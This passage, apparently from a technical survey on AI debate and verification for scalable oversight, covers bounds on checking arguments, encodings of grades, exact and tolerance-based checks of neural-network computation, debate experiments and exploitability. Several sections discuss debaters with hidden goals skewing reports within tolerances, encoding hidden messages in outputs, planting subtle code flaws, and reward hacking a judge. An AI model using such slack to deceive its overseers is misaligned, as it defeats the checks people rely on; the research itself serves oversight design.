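In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob uses the same method against every Alice and on every question, so honest play can be a dominant strategy and not just part of a Stackelberg equilibrium. A judge worried about a particular answer can repeat the debate until the risk is small enough. The figure of 1/ρ^d is a minimum, and Bob could win more often if he knew where the error was and went straight to it.

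This also makes training simpler, because Bob only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument and doesn't need extra updates each time her strategy changes. But Alice can still lie without being caught in as many as 1,023 out of 1,024 debates, so training has to run many debates before the penalty for lying has much effect.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker who sees Alice's entire tree of claims, can talk to her without limit, and asks the oracle m questions. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every bottom claim asks the oracle a different question. Then some change to the oracle's answers reverses the correct verdict but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d.

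The proof places an error where the checker is least likely to look. The checker asks m questions, so its probabilities of asking about each bottom claim add up to at most m. Let R be the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree, and draw a sensitive block at random in proportion to its weight in the optimal solution. Any given bottom claim is in the drawn block with probability at most 1/R, so the checker's probabilities for the claims in the block add up to at most m/R on average. Some block therefore has a total of at most m/R. Now flip the oracle's answers on that block and let Alice behave exactly as before. The verdict should change, but the checker can notice a difference only if it asks about a claim in the block. Li and colleagues complete the proof by showing that sensitivity multiplies from one level to the next, so R is at least ρ^d.

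To be right 95% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. With five rounds (d = 5) and ρ = 4, that is 922 questions, and the protocol uses 3,070. The proof holds whatever Alice and the checker say to each other, so replacing yes-or-no claims with probabilities can't lower this minimum.

The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, although Bob's usually take no human time. Li and colleagues point out that doubly efficient debate could settle the same tree with a single question to the oracle, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion bottom claims. The bound also applies only to this particular tree, and a less fragile argument for the same conclusion could take much less work to check.

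### Sensitivity of a grade

Suppose a rubric has 255 yes-or-no items worth one point each, every item has a settled answer, and Alice's answers add up to 183. The sensitivity depends on what she claims about the total.

| Alice's claim | Errors needed to make it false | Sensitivity | Random items to check for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grade is at least 128 | 56 | 3.3 | 9 |
| The grade is within 12 points of 183 | 13 | 19.6 | 58 |
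| The grade is exactly 183 | 1 | 255 | nearly all |
| The grade is an odd number | 1 | 255 | nearly all |

For the claim about 128, the judge draws only from the 183 items that Alice marked yes. The first and last rows are also the first and last bits of the eight-bit grade, so two bits of the same number can differ in sensitivity by a factor of almost 80.

Now suppose Alice gives 183 as a continuous report. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026) extends fractional block sensitivity to functions with values between 0 and 1. The extended definition uses how much flipping a block changes the result, not just whether it does. For the rubric's total divided by 255, each item contributes 1/255, so the sensitivity is exactly 1 however many items there are. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a theorem by Agarwal and Ben-David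 that the sensitivity of any degree-k polynomial with values between 0 and 1 is at most (π²/4)k². A weighted average has degree 1, so its sensitivity can't exceed about 2.5.

The earlier proof carries over with one change. If Alice's report is off by a fraction δ of the scale, the dual weights on her false answers add up to at least δ, and Bob draws one of them with probability at least δ divided by the sensitivity. For the rubric, an error of 13 points gives him a chance of at least 13/255 per draw, the same as for the yes-or-no claim that the grade is within 12 points of 183. The grade takes few draws to check because of the tolerance, which Alice can include as easily in a yes-or-no claim as in a continuous report. This comparison follows from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

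When the output has to be exact, random checks are little better than checking everything. The judge then needs a Bob who can find the error, as in the location protocol.

### Checking without a second debater

Checking 58 random items doesn't require Bob. *How to Avoid Debate* develops this idea into a protocol for *robust* computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The claim that the grade is within 12 points of 183 can stay true despite 12 errors out of 255, or about 4.7%.

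Alice first runs M and records every query to the oracle with its answer. She commits to this record with a hash tree, which produces a short code that fixes the whole list and lets her reveal any entry later. She also gives a short cryptographic proof that M, run with the answers in her list, outputs yes. The judge then picks on the order of 1/ε entries at random, Alice reveals them, and the judge checks them against the oracle. If the true output is no, more than a fraction ε of her answers must be wrong, so the judge is likely to find one. When ε is 1%, checking about 300 entries gives the judge a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer, even if M made millions of queries.

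This removes the assumption that one debater is honest, but instead assumes that Alice doesn't have enough computing power to break the cryptography. The paper also has versions that are secure against unlimited computing power, but these take many more rounds.

Robustness is a stricter condition than low sensitivity, as Li and colleagues point out, because it treats all answers alike. Suppose a report passes if an expert finds no plagiarism and most of 99 other items hold, and 66 of them do. One wrong answer about plagiarism changes the result, so a judge who checks answers at random may have to check nearly all 100. But the fractional block sensitivity is only about 4.9. Bob checks the plagiarism answer about one time in five and spreads his other checks over the 66 items that hold. The two methods also suit different kinds of argument, because the single-prover protocol needs M to be written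 out in full at the start, whereas in the debate Alice can invent each split as she goes.

In both methods, Alice must not know which answers the judge or Bob will check. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) replaces the conversation with a single written proof and hides the choice of checks in the judge's secret key. The paper also shows why some secrecy is needed. If anyone can verify the proof, using short public settings and a fixed procedure that queries the oracle far fewer times than M does, then a cheating prover can get a false result accepted, even when M only takes a majority vote and the result is robust.

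### Why human judgement remains a black box

The classical single-prover methods don't need a robust computation, but they do need to see how every step of it works.

The best-known example is the theorem IP = PSPACE, by which one untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. The verifier evaluates them at randomly chosen large numbers, where a false formula almost always gives a different value from the true one, so a tiny error that would be hard to find among the zeros and ones shows up nearly everywhere.

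Now suppose one step is to ask an expert whether a study has a clear flaw. To use the same method, the verifier would have to ask the expert about a study whose description has one bit replaced by 4,181, which is a meaningless question. Li and colleagues say one would need to be able to "read the code" that implements human judgement.

A result *relativises* if it still holds when everyone has access to the same black-box oracle. The 2018 theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativises because the judge only has to ask the oracle ordinary questions, but IP = PSPACE does not relativise. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that the single-prover method can still work when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the judge then asks only one question. Standard techniques can put a database into this form, but nobody knows how to do this for an expert's opinion.

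Barbara, Chiesa and Guan prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024) that no cleverer single-prover method can work for every computation. Their proof uses computations that query a random oracle, whose answers follow no pattern. A prover can run such a computation correctly except for one false oracle answer, and a verifier who queries the oracle far fewer times than the computation does will usually miss it. The result holds even if the verifier can question the prover at length and the prover has limited computing power.

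Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, describe the known ways around this limit. Debate assumes an honest opponent, and the single-prover protocol assumes a robust computation. In their alternative, the oracle digitally signs each answer. Alice then can't change even one answer without forging a signature, so fragile computations are no longer a problem. In Goldwasser and Kalai's version, the verifier doesn't have to query the oracle.

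Signatures work well for a database or a laboratory that can sign its results automatically. They save much less when the oracle is a person, because someone has to answer every question M asks and sign each answer. For the grading rubric, the experts would have to answer all the hundreds of questions, whereas in a debate the debaters predict most of the answers.

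## Rounding, encodings and tests on working systems

A rubric with settled answers gives a whole number such as 183, which has one binary form. The average of many experts' grades is rarely a whole number, so a debate that works in bits has to round it, and rounding can create disputes between debaters who almost agree.

### When honest debaters disagree about every bit

Suppose the experts' true average is 128.0. Alice estimates 127.9 and Bob estimates 128.1, both well within a tolerance of two points. If they drop the fraction, Alice's grade is 127, or 01111111, and Bob's is 128, or 10000000, so they disagree about all eight bits. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give them both 128, but the same problem would then arise for estimates of 127.4 and 127.6, which would become 127 and 128.

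If Bob disputes the first bit, the judge has to decide whether the average is at least 128. By Hoeffding's inequality, the judge needs about 12 million grades to tell an average of 127.9 from one of 128.1 with 95% confidence. If the average is exactly 128, even that many grades aren't enough, because the sample average will fall below 128 about half the time.

Disputes over the first bit are rare. If averages are spread evenly over the scale, two estimates 0.2 apart fall on either side of 128 for only about one report in 1,280. But they fall on either side of some whole number for one report in five, and moving from one whole number to the next changes about two bits on average.

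No fixed rule for turning averages into bits can avoid this. As the average rises from 0 to 255, the string of bits has to change somewhere, and two honest estimates can always fall on opposite sides of the change. A better encoding can only make such disagreements rare or harmless. The problem arises when the bits have to record one particular number. The noisy-judge protocol avoids it because it draws each bit at random and the judge checks only the bit's probability.

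### Four ways to write the grade

The figures for the four encodings below follow from their definitions and don't come from a published debate protocol.

With *randomised rounding*, the debaters commit to their estimates and then draw a shared random number between 0 and 1. Each adds this number to their estimate and rounds down. An estimate of 127.9 becomes 128 nine times in ten and 127 otherwise, so the rounded grades average exactly 127.9. The debaters can draw the number as they do in the noisy-judge protocol, so that neither controls it. They have to share the number because two debaters who both estimated 127.5 and rounded independently would disagree half the time.

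With a shared draw, estimates of 127.9 and 128.1 give different grades 20% of the time. This is no better on average than dropping the fraction, but the risk is the same for every report instead of being higher for those near a boundary. Rounding to multiples of 16, with a random number between 0 and 16, cuts the risk to 1.25%, but the grade can then be off by almost 16 points. If sampling error puts the judge's estimate two points from the true average, the two round to different multiples of 16 about one time in eight.

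A *Gray code* numbers the grades so that neighbouring grades differ in only one bit. In the standard version, the first bit is the same as in ordinary binary, and each later bit records whether the ordinary bit differs from the one before it. The grade 127 becomes 01000000 and 128 becomes 11000000. Alice and Bob now disagree only about the first bit, but that bit still records whether the grade is at least 128, which the judge can't settle.

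Gray code helps if the judge lets a bit stand whenever it is too close to call. In ordinary binary, all eight bits change between 127 and 128, so if the average is 128, they are all too close to call and Alice could write any grade from 0 to 255. In Gray code, if the judge allows two points of leeway, only the first bit and the last two are too close to call, and Alice can reach only the grades from 124 to 131. A wrong first bit turns a grade of k into 255 − k, which is a one-point error at 128 but turns 183 into 72. The large errors are therefore far from the boundary, where the judge can easily catch them. The last bits are awkward to judge because the final one, for example, records whether the grade leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 4.

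*Signed digits* give Alice three choices at each step. She starts at 128 and moves up 64 points, down 64 points or not at all. She then has the same choice with 32 points, 16, and so on down to 1. Her choices lead to overlapping ranges of grades. If she moves down first, she can still reach any grade up to about 128, and if she stays where she is, she can reach any grade from about 64 to 192. She can therefore correctly write 96 as either 128 − 64 + 32 or 128 − 32.

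If the debaters' estimates are 127.9 and 128.1, both stay at 128 throughout. If their estimates are 95.9 and 96.1, their first moves might differ, but both moves leave 96 within reach. If Alice always moves as close as she can to the true average, her first move leaves a margin of at least 32 points, and the judge can confirm it with about 120 grades. The margin halves with each move, so the number of grades needed quadruples, reaching about 480,000 for the seventh. Alice could instead stop after four moves, with a grade within 8 points of the average. Checking the fourth move takes about 7,500 grades.

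A *threshold list* replaces the eight bits with 255 claims, from "at least 1" to "at least 255", like the questions used to extend prover-estimator debate to grades. One wrong claim changes the grade by only one point. Alice and Bob disagree only about "at least 128", and the judge can refuse to hear a dispute over a single point.

Large errors are easy to check with this list. Suppose Alice says the grade is 90 when the average is 183. She is wrong about every threshold from 91 to 183, and Bob can dispute any of them. If he picks 137, the judge's estimate can be off by as much as 46 points without changing the ruling, so about 57 grades are enough for the estimate.

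The number 183 fixes all 255 bits, so Alice can state her grade instead of writing them out. Bob can name a threshold in eight bits. The threshold list is then a continuous report that the judge checks with one yes-or-no question.

| Encoding | Length | Honest estimates of 127.9 and 128.1 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary | 8 bits | All 8 bits differ | The judge can't settle the dispute |
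| Randomised rounding to multiples of 16 | 5 bits | Grades differ 1.25% of the time | The grade can be off by almost 16 points |
| Gray code | 8 bits | 1 bit differs | A wrong first bit can move the grade by 255 points |
| Signed digits | 7 digits, or 14 bits | No digits differ | Later digits need much more accurate checks |
| Threshold list | 255 bits, or one number | 1 claim differs, worth one point | The judge must ignore small disputes |

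Signed digits and threshold lists handle values near a boundary best. Both accept more than one answer there, so an honest debater never has to prove which side a close value falls on. The tolerance on a continuous report also allows more than one answer.

### Neural networks with exact arithmetic

Engineers face the same choice when they check neural-network computations. Computers usually store a neural network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and different types of GPU add them in different orders.

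These tiny differences can change what a language model writes. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most likely next word. Some protocols accept a result unless someone challenges it. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that their procedure for settling disputes no longer works if honest parties can get different results.

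*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by making all honest parties add in the same order. It is a form of refereed delegation, in which a referee with little computing power settles the dispute if two providers get different results for the same job.

1. For a training job, the providers send *hashes*, short codes that fix the contents, of the checkpoints they saved along the way. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge. The providers re-run that interval with more frequent checkpoints until one training step remains.
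2. The providers send hashes for every operator in that step. An operator is a basic operation such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operator on which they disagree.
3. If the providers agree on the operator's inputs but not its output, the referee runs that operator and rejects the provider who got it wrong.

As in the location-checking protocols, the referee checks only one step, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. If the providers save 20 checkpoints at each level, they re-run less than 6% of the training during a dispute. Saving 100 checkpoints reduces this to about 1%, but increases storage for a model with 8 billion parameters from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

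Fixing the order of additions slows the computation. On an A100 GPU, a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train. On the smaller T4, the figures were 218% and 374%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 98% longer to run on an A100 with more memory. The client also pays two providers to do the same job. Arun and colleagues' software supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU per provider.

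With exact arithmetic, Verde's design ensures that the referee always accepts the honest result if one provider is honest and nobody can forge a hash. Arun and colleagues don't test how often Verde catches a cheating provider.

They also describe an earlier method, by Srivastava and others, that handles rounding boundaries directly. Each party calculates with extra precision and then rounds. When a value is close to a boundary, the first party records which way it rounded, and anyone who checks the work copies that choice. These records took up 18 megabytes per training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes the more radical option of replacing floating-point numbers with integers or fixed-point numbers. This makes the computation easier to prove correct but changes the calculation the model performs.

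Exact checks now slow computation much less than they once did. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Eigen Labs, describes a system in which everyone must use the same type of GPU and the same software. Its matrix-multiplication code ran at 95–98% of normal speed, and all 10,000 test runs matched exactly. If someone disputes a result, a committee re-runs the job and votes on whether the output is identical. Results from two different types of GPU never matched, so a provider can't substitute another type.

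*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduces results exactly without changing the provider's software. The provider records the GPU type, the model's weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between GPUs and how many requests the system processed together. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. In a test on one part of a language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The method fails when a GPU adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, as still happens with some compressed models. Cankaya did not test the method on training, where this kind of addition is more common.

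### Neural networks with a tolerance

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows honest results to differ slightly. A provider, in Alice's role, runs a model and publishes a commitment to the result. A challenger, in Bob's role, can re-run the model and object if the results differ by more than a tolerance. The provider then splits the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the tolerance. They repeat this until a single operator remains.

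Yao and colleagues use two kinds of tolerance for the final check. The theoretical tolerance comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If a computer adds n numbers one after another, its error is at most

γ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

Here u is the largest relative error in one operation, which is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. This bound assumes that every rounding error pushes the result in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, γ can be lowered to about 4u√n with at least 99.93% confidence. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, that makes the bound 16 times tighter.

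Yao and colleagues measured the tolerance by running each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU. For each operator, they recorded how far the honest results differed and tripled the largest differences. For language models, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. Applying the measured tolerances requires a committee with an honest majority, and each member must re-run the operator.

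To test both kinds, Yao and colleagues acted as a cheating provider who knew the tolerances. They made small changes throughout the computation, each within its tolerance, to push the model towards a wrong answer of their choice. The table gives the highest success rate in any group of target answers.

| Tolerance | BERT-large (text) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |
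| Theoretical, independent errors | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Theoretical, worst case | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

The measured tolerance raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, and it still blocked every attack when Yao and colleagues made it three times looser. They tried attacks on 1,250 targets, so the results can't rule out a success rate of up to about 0.24%. The worst-case tolerance is mathematically sound but too loose to protect BERT-large, so a tolerance has to be close to the differences that occur between honest results.

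Using a tolerance adds little to the running time. Yao and colleagues report 0.3% extra time for Qwen3-8B, and a dispute requires the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computing as one ordinary run. Results from Alves and colleagues and from Cankaya have reduced what looked in 2025 like a clear advantage over Verde. The stronger reason to use a tolerance now is that a provider and a challenger can use different hardware without reproducing each other's rounding.

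A tolerance doesn't remove the boundary problem when the final output is a choice, such as a language model's next word. If two words have nearly equal scores, a permitted error can change which one the model picks. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a tie-break in advance, such as dictionary order or a pseudo-random choice. But the parties also need a limit for what counts as a near-tie, and two honest runs can fall on opposite sides of that limit.

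Near-ties are common enough to matter but rare enough to handle separately. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a method that uses a slower, exact check only when the two most likely words have close scores. Making outputs reproducible took exact checks on 18.56% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.05% for Qwen2.5-14B. These results apply when the model always picks the most likely word.

When a model draws its words at random, shared randomness helps, as it does for the grade. Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the checker use the same random seed, and more than 98% of their tokens (words or parts of words) match. For each token that doesn't match, the checker measures how close the provider's token came to being chosen in the checker's own run. If the average gap over many tokens is too large, the checker flags the provider. With 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly distinguished honest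 runs from runs in which the provider had secretly compressed the model to 4 bits. For one model, small changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different types of GPU, because the honest results varied more.

These systems are much easier to check than a debate about human judgement, because a referee can re-run an operator with little compute and honest results typically differ by only a few millionths. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a panel's average grade to within a millionth of the scale could take 1.8 trillion grades. Exact checks can therefore work for the mechanical steps of a grading rubric, but a panel's average grade needs a much wider tolerance than any in these tests.

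### What language-model debates have tested

Many earlier experiments asked the judge to choose between two answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one from 2024 that trained debaters on questions about a text and raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. It also reports that when the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not do significantly better than asking the judge directly.

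Other experiments measure how confident the judge is. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or advice from a single AI system. Debate made them more accurate and better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This held even for people with strong prior beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' accuracy and confidence before and after a debate, and its title gives the result. Confidence ratings are continuous, but they come from the judge, not a debater.

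*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also tests debate with open-ended answers. One model writes a program or solves a visual puzzle by filling in a grid. A critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The tasks included 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. A puzzle solution counts as correct only if the whole grid is right, so the judge gives a one-bit verdict on an exact answer many bits long.

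The experiment compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the first model defends its solution without a critic. It measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and had no significant effect for the other two. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. A critic could help by giving an input that made the program fail or by showing that a grid broke the puzzle's pattern. As in the location protocol, one specific error was enough to refute a long answer.

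Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. More rounds of argument made no measurable difference. These conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairs of models are too few to establish them as a rule.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind. One debater, Alice, solves a mathematics problem and gives a final answer in her own words or symbols. The other, Bob, writes a short critique. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the answer is correct, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour. If six of the eight votes favour her, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

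| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. It also kept Alice's accuracy near its peak for much longer. Without a critic, she learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and her accuracy fell as training continued. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of Bob's critiques because in early tests without a limit, he won almost every debate by writing more.

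Alice's reward is a fraction, but it isn't a continuous report, because neither debater states it or can dispute it. It is also a rough measure of the judge's view. Eight votes give only nine possible values, and if the judge would accept an answer half the time, the average of eight votes is typically off by about 0.18. Errors of that size matter little for training, where they average out, but they would be too large to certify a grade within 0.05.

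Guan and Hou's trial of prover-estimator debate involved continuous reports, since that protocol requires Bob to state probabilities. In the experiments on programs, puzzles and mathematics, Bob criticised a complete answer, the judge ruled on the complete answer, and Bob could not abort at a single step. No published experiment appears to compare bit-by-bit debate with continuous reports on the same task. A fair comparison would give both designs the same debaters and the same number of expert answers, and include some reports with average grades close to 128.

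## What a debater can exploit in each design

*Exploitability* covers two problems. In game theory, it means the amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply to an opponent's strategy. This amount is zero at an equilibrium, so it measures how far training is from reaching one. In the second sense, a debater may be able to choose among several answers that all pass the judge's checks, and can use that choice for a hidden purpose. More training doesn't remove this freedom, because the rules allow it.

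### One large choice or many small ones

A debater's *regret* after T debates is the total payoff the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus the total payoff the debater received. In a zero-sum game such as debate, if both debaters have low average regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. If each debater's regret averages at most 0.01 per debate, neither could gain more than 0.02 per debate by departing from their average strategy while the other keeps theirs.

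Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat a whole message as one move. A message of m bits gives Alice N = 2^m options, and a good learning algorithm keeps her regret to about

√(T ln N) = √(T × m × ln 2).

Doubling the length of the message squares the number of options but only doubles the number of debates she needs.

Alice could instead write the m bits one at a time, with two options for each. *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (Farina, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that regret in a game with several moves grows as √(T × Q × ln A), where A is the largest number of options at any move and Q is roughly the number of moves a complete strategy must plan for. If Alice learns nothing new between bits, Q is about m and A is 2, so the bound is the same as for writing all m bits in one move.

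If Alice learns something new, her strategy has to cover every possibility. In the noisy-judge protocol, a joint coin flip sets each bit after she reports its probability. For an eight-bit grade, she needs a report ready for each of the 255 possible sequences of earlier bits, counting the empty sequence before the first bit. The table shows how many debates bring her average regret down to 0.01, calculated from a standard form of the bound, √(T ln N / 2) for payoffs between 0 and 1.

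| What Alice has to learn | Choices in a complete strategy | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| An average grade | 1 choice among 100 values | 23,000 |
| An exact 8-bit grade, in one move | 1 choice among 256 | 28,000 |
| An exact 8-bit grade, one bit at a time | 8 choices between 2 | 28,000 |
| A 256-bit plan, in one move | 1 choice among 2^256 | 890,000 |
| A probability for each bit of an 8-bit grade | 255 choices among 100 values | 5.9 million |

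By this measure, moving one bit at a time is no easier to learn than making one large move. Learning a probability for each bit takes 255 times as many debates as learning one average grade, but it gives Alice the whole distribution of grades, not just the average.

These figures assume that after each debate, Alice can tell how every option would have done. No computer can list 2^256 plans, so Chen and colleagues assume a tool that finds the best reply to the opponent's past play. Even with a perfect tool, a fast algorithm that relies on it has regret that grows with √N in the worst case. If the tool adds random noise to the payoffs before it picks a reply, regret is again bounded by √(T ln N). Chen and colleagues tested this idea with GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions. Adding noise to both the judge's feedback and the debaters' choice of words made the judge significantly more likely to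 pick the right answer (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence because it comes from the best of three noisy variants.

In ordinary training, Alice learns only the outcome of the debate she actually had. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) gives a worst case in which H successive choices among A options are as hard to learn as one choice among A^H. *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (2022) uses a similar example, where the only reward comes after the last choice and depends on every choice. Splitting a plan into bits therefore doesn't help if Alice learns only that she lost.

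Alice can learn much faster if she hears where she went wrong. Suppose she has to find one correct 256-bit string by trial and error. If Bob names her first wrong bit after each loss, she needs at most 256 corrections. If the judge says only "wrong", she may need almost 2^256 attempts. Language models don't guess blindly, so real training falls between these extremes, but the example shows an advantage of bit-by-bit disputes that the regret bounds don't reflect.

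If both debaters also earned a bonus for brevity, for example, the same regret bounds would hold. But their payoffs would no longer be exactly opposite, so low regret would guarantee only a weaker kind of equilibrium. A stronger guarantee requires low *swap regret*, which means that a debater couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one move with another. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) gives an algorithm whose swap regret grows as √(T r³ log r), where r is the number of moves worth considering. The algorithm suits language, where most strings of words are nonsense, but only if r is small.

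Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier work on regret assumes the equilibrium answer is correct. In their model, the debaters don't know at first what the judge will accept. For some questions, opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. If the debaters compete, Lechner and colleagues recommend training them to minimise regret instead of simply counting wins and losses.

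### Small misreports cost very little

A continuous report needs a payment that rewards accuracy, and a common choice is the squared-error, or quadratic, score. Suppose Alice reports a probability q for an event whose true probability is p. She pays (q − Y)², where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her average payment is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A truthful report minimises a debater's expected penalty, but an error of 0.02 adds only 0.02² = 0.0004. If 70% of experts would say yes and Alice reports 72%, it takes about 8,000 debates to distinguish the extra penalty from chance with 95% confidence.

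A dispute with Bob gives her a stronger incentive. Under the payment rule from the average-grade protocol, Bob gains 0.02 on average by betting that 72% is too high, which is 50 times as much. His winnings also vary more from one debate to the next, but he can show a clear profit after about 2,000 debates.

The difference matters if Alice has a hidden goal that is worth b to her for each unit she shifts the report. With the squared-error score, a shift of δ earns her bδ − δ², which is largest when δ = b/2. Even a very weak goal therefore makes some misreporting worthwhile. If Bob always catches the error and bets against it, she earns bδ − δ, so she has no reason to misreport unless b is greater than 1.

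Under a squared-error score, a debater can reduce the total penalty for a misreport by spreading it over several rounds. A single report that is off by 0.16 incurs a penalty of 0.0256. Eight reports that are each off by 0.02 can shift the distribution of grades by nearly as much, but their penalties total only 8 × 0.0004 = 0.0032. A squared-error score therefore suits a single continuous report better than a series of bit probabilities.

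Other scores help in some cases. Under the logarithmic score that Barnes and Christiano used, a debater who reports 1% when the truth is 3% loses 0.013 on average, about 33 times the loss under squared error. Near 50%, however, an error of two percentage points loses the debater only 0.0008. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares how strongly different scores reward precision and finds that none is best for every measure of error. Of these, the quadratic score does best when large errors matter much more than small ones.

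*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) studies how to reward a forecaster for learning more before reporting. In the worst case, the quadratic score's reward for extra knowledge shrinks with the square of the amount there is to learn. No rule chosen without knowing the forecaster's starting beliefs does much better. A judge who knows those beliefs can use a V-shaped rule, whose reward rises steadily as the forecast moves away from them, so even a small discovery earns a meaningful reward.

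The quadratic score also stops rewarding the truth when a forecaster dislikes risk, according to *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). This matters less for debaters trained to maximise their average reward.

### Freedom that the rules leave open

If an output has only one correct value and the judge checks it exactly, a debater can pass only by giving that value. With a tolerance of two points, Alice can choose among five grades for a report that deserves 183, and with a tolerance of 12 points, she can choose among 25. Under the 12-point tolerance, she could add 12 points to the grade of every report that recommends a particular company's products, and each grade would pass.

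Alice has the same freedom without any tolerance when several outputs are valid. If a million plans are valid, she can choose the one that best serves a hidden goal, and no step in her proof of its validity will be false. Even when the output is fixed, she may have a choice of arguments. Holland and colleagues found that a debate can reach the right verdict while its transcript conveys more information than is needed for the verdict.

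Randomised rounding only partly solves the problem for grades. When grades are rounded to multiples of 16, a two-point upward shift leaves the rounded grade unchanged seven times in eight and otherwise raises it by 16 points, so Alice still adds two points on average.

Requiring the first valid plan in dictionary order removes a debater's choice among valid plans, but finding that plan may take an exhaustive search. Drawing each bit at random could combine bits from different valid plans into an invalid one. The debaters would have to draw a complete valid plan at random, which is hard when nobody can list them all.

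### Unexploitable search

Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, propose a game that gives Alice a reason to vary her choices. They consider low-stakes tasks, where no single bad output is a catastrophe but a pattern of them could be. For example, an AI that writes code could add a few subtle security flaws to each program and exploit them all later.

Let x be a task, y an output and R(x, y) the visible reward, between 0 and 1. Alice may have a secret reward S(x, y), or she may want to encode a hidden message z in her choice of y. Pfau and Irving want a game whose approximate equilibria keep her average visible reward within ε of a near-optimal system's and prevent her from scoring well on S or sending much of z. They expect that blocking hidden messages would also largely stop her from pursuing a secret reward, because both depend on steering the choice of y.

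One existing approach rewards randomness directly. Ideally, Alice would produce each output with a probability proportional to its visible reward, which would leave no room for a message. Pfau and Irving think this ideal is usually too hard to compute. A system that falls short of it can look more random without becoming safer, for instance by varying variable names in its code.

Their game works as follows.

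1. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some outputs as evil, and doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If Bob's classifier doesn't label her output as evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output with a similar visible reward that the classifier doesn't label as evil.

Suppose four hospital rotas are equally good. Bob's best strategy is to pick one at random and label everything else evil. Alice can't see which one he picked, so her best strategy is also to choose at random, and she wins one time in four. If she always chose her favourite rota, Bob would label it evil, offer a different one and win every time. With unlimited computing power and a reward of either 0 or 1, the only equilibrium has Alice choosing uniformly among the outputs with reward 1. The word "evil" is misleading because Bob doesn't need to know which outputs are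 harmful.
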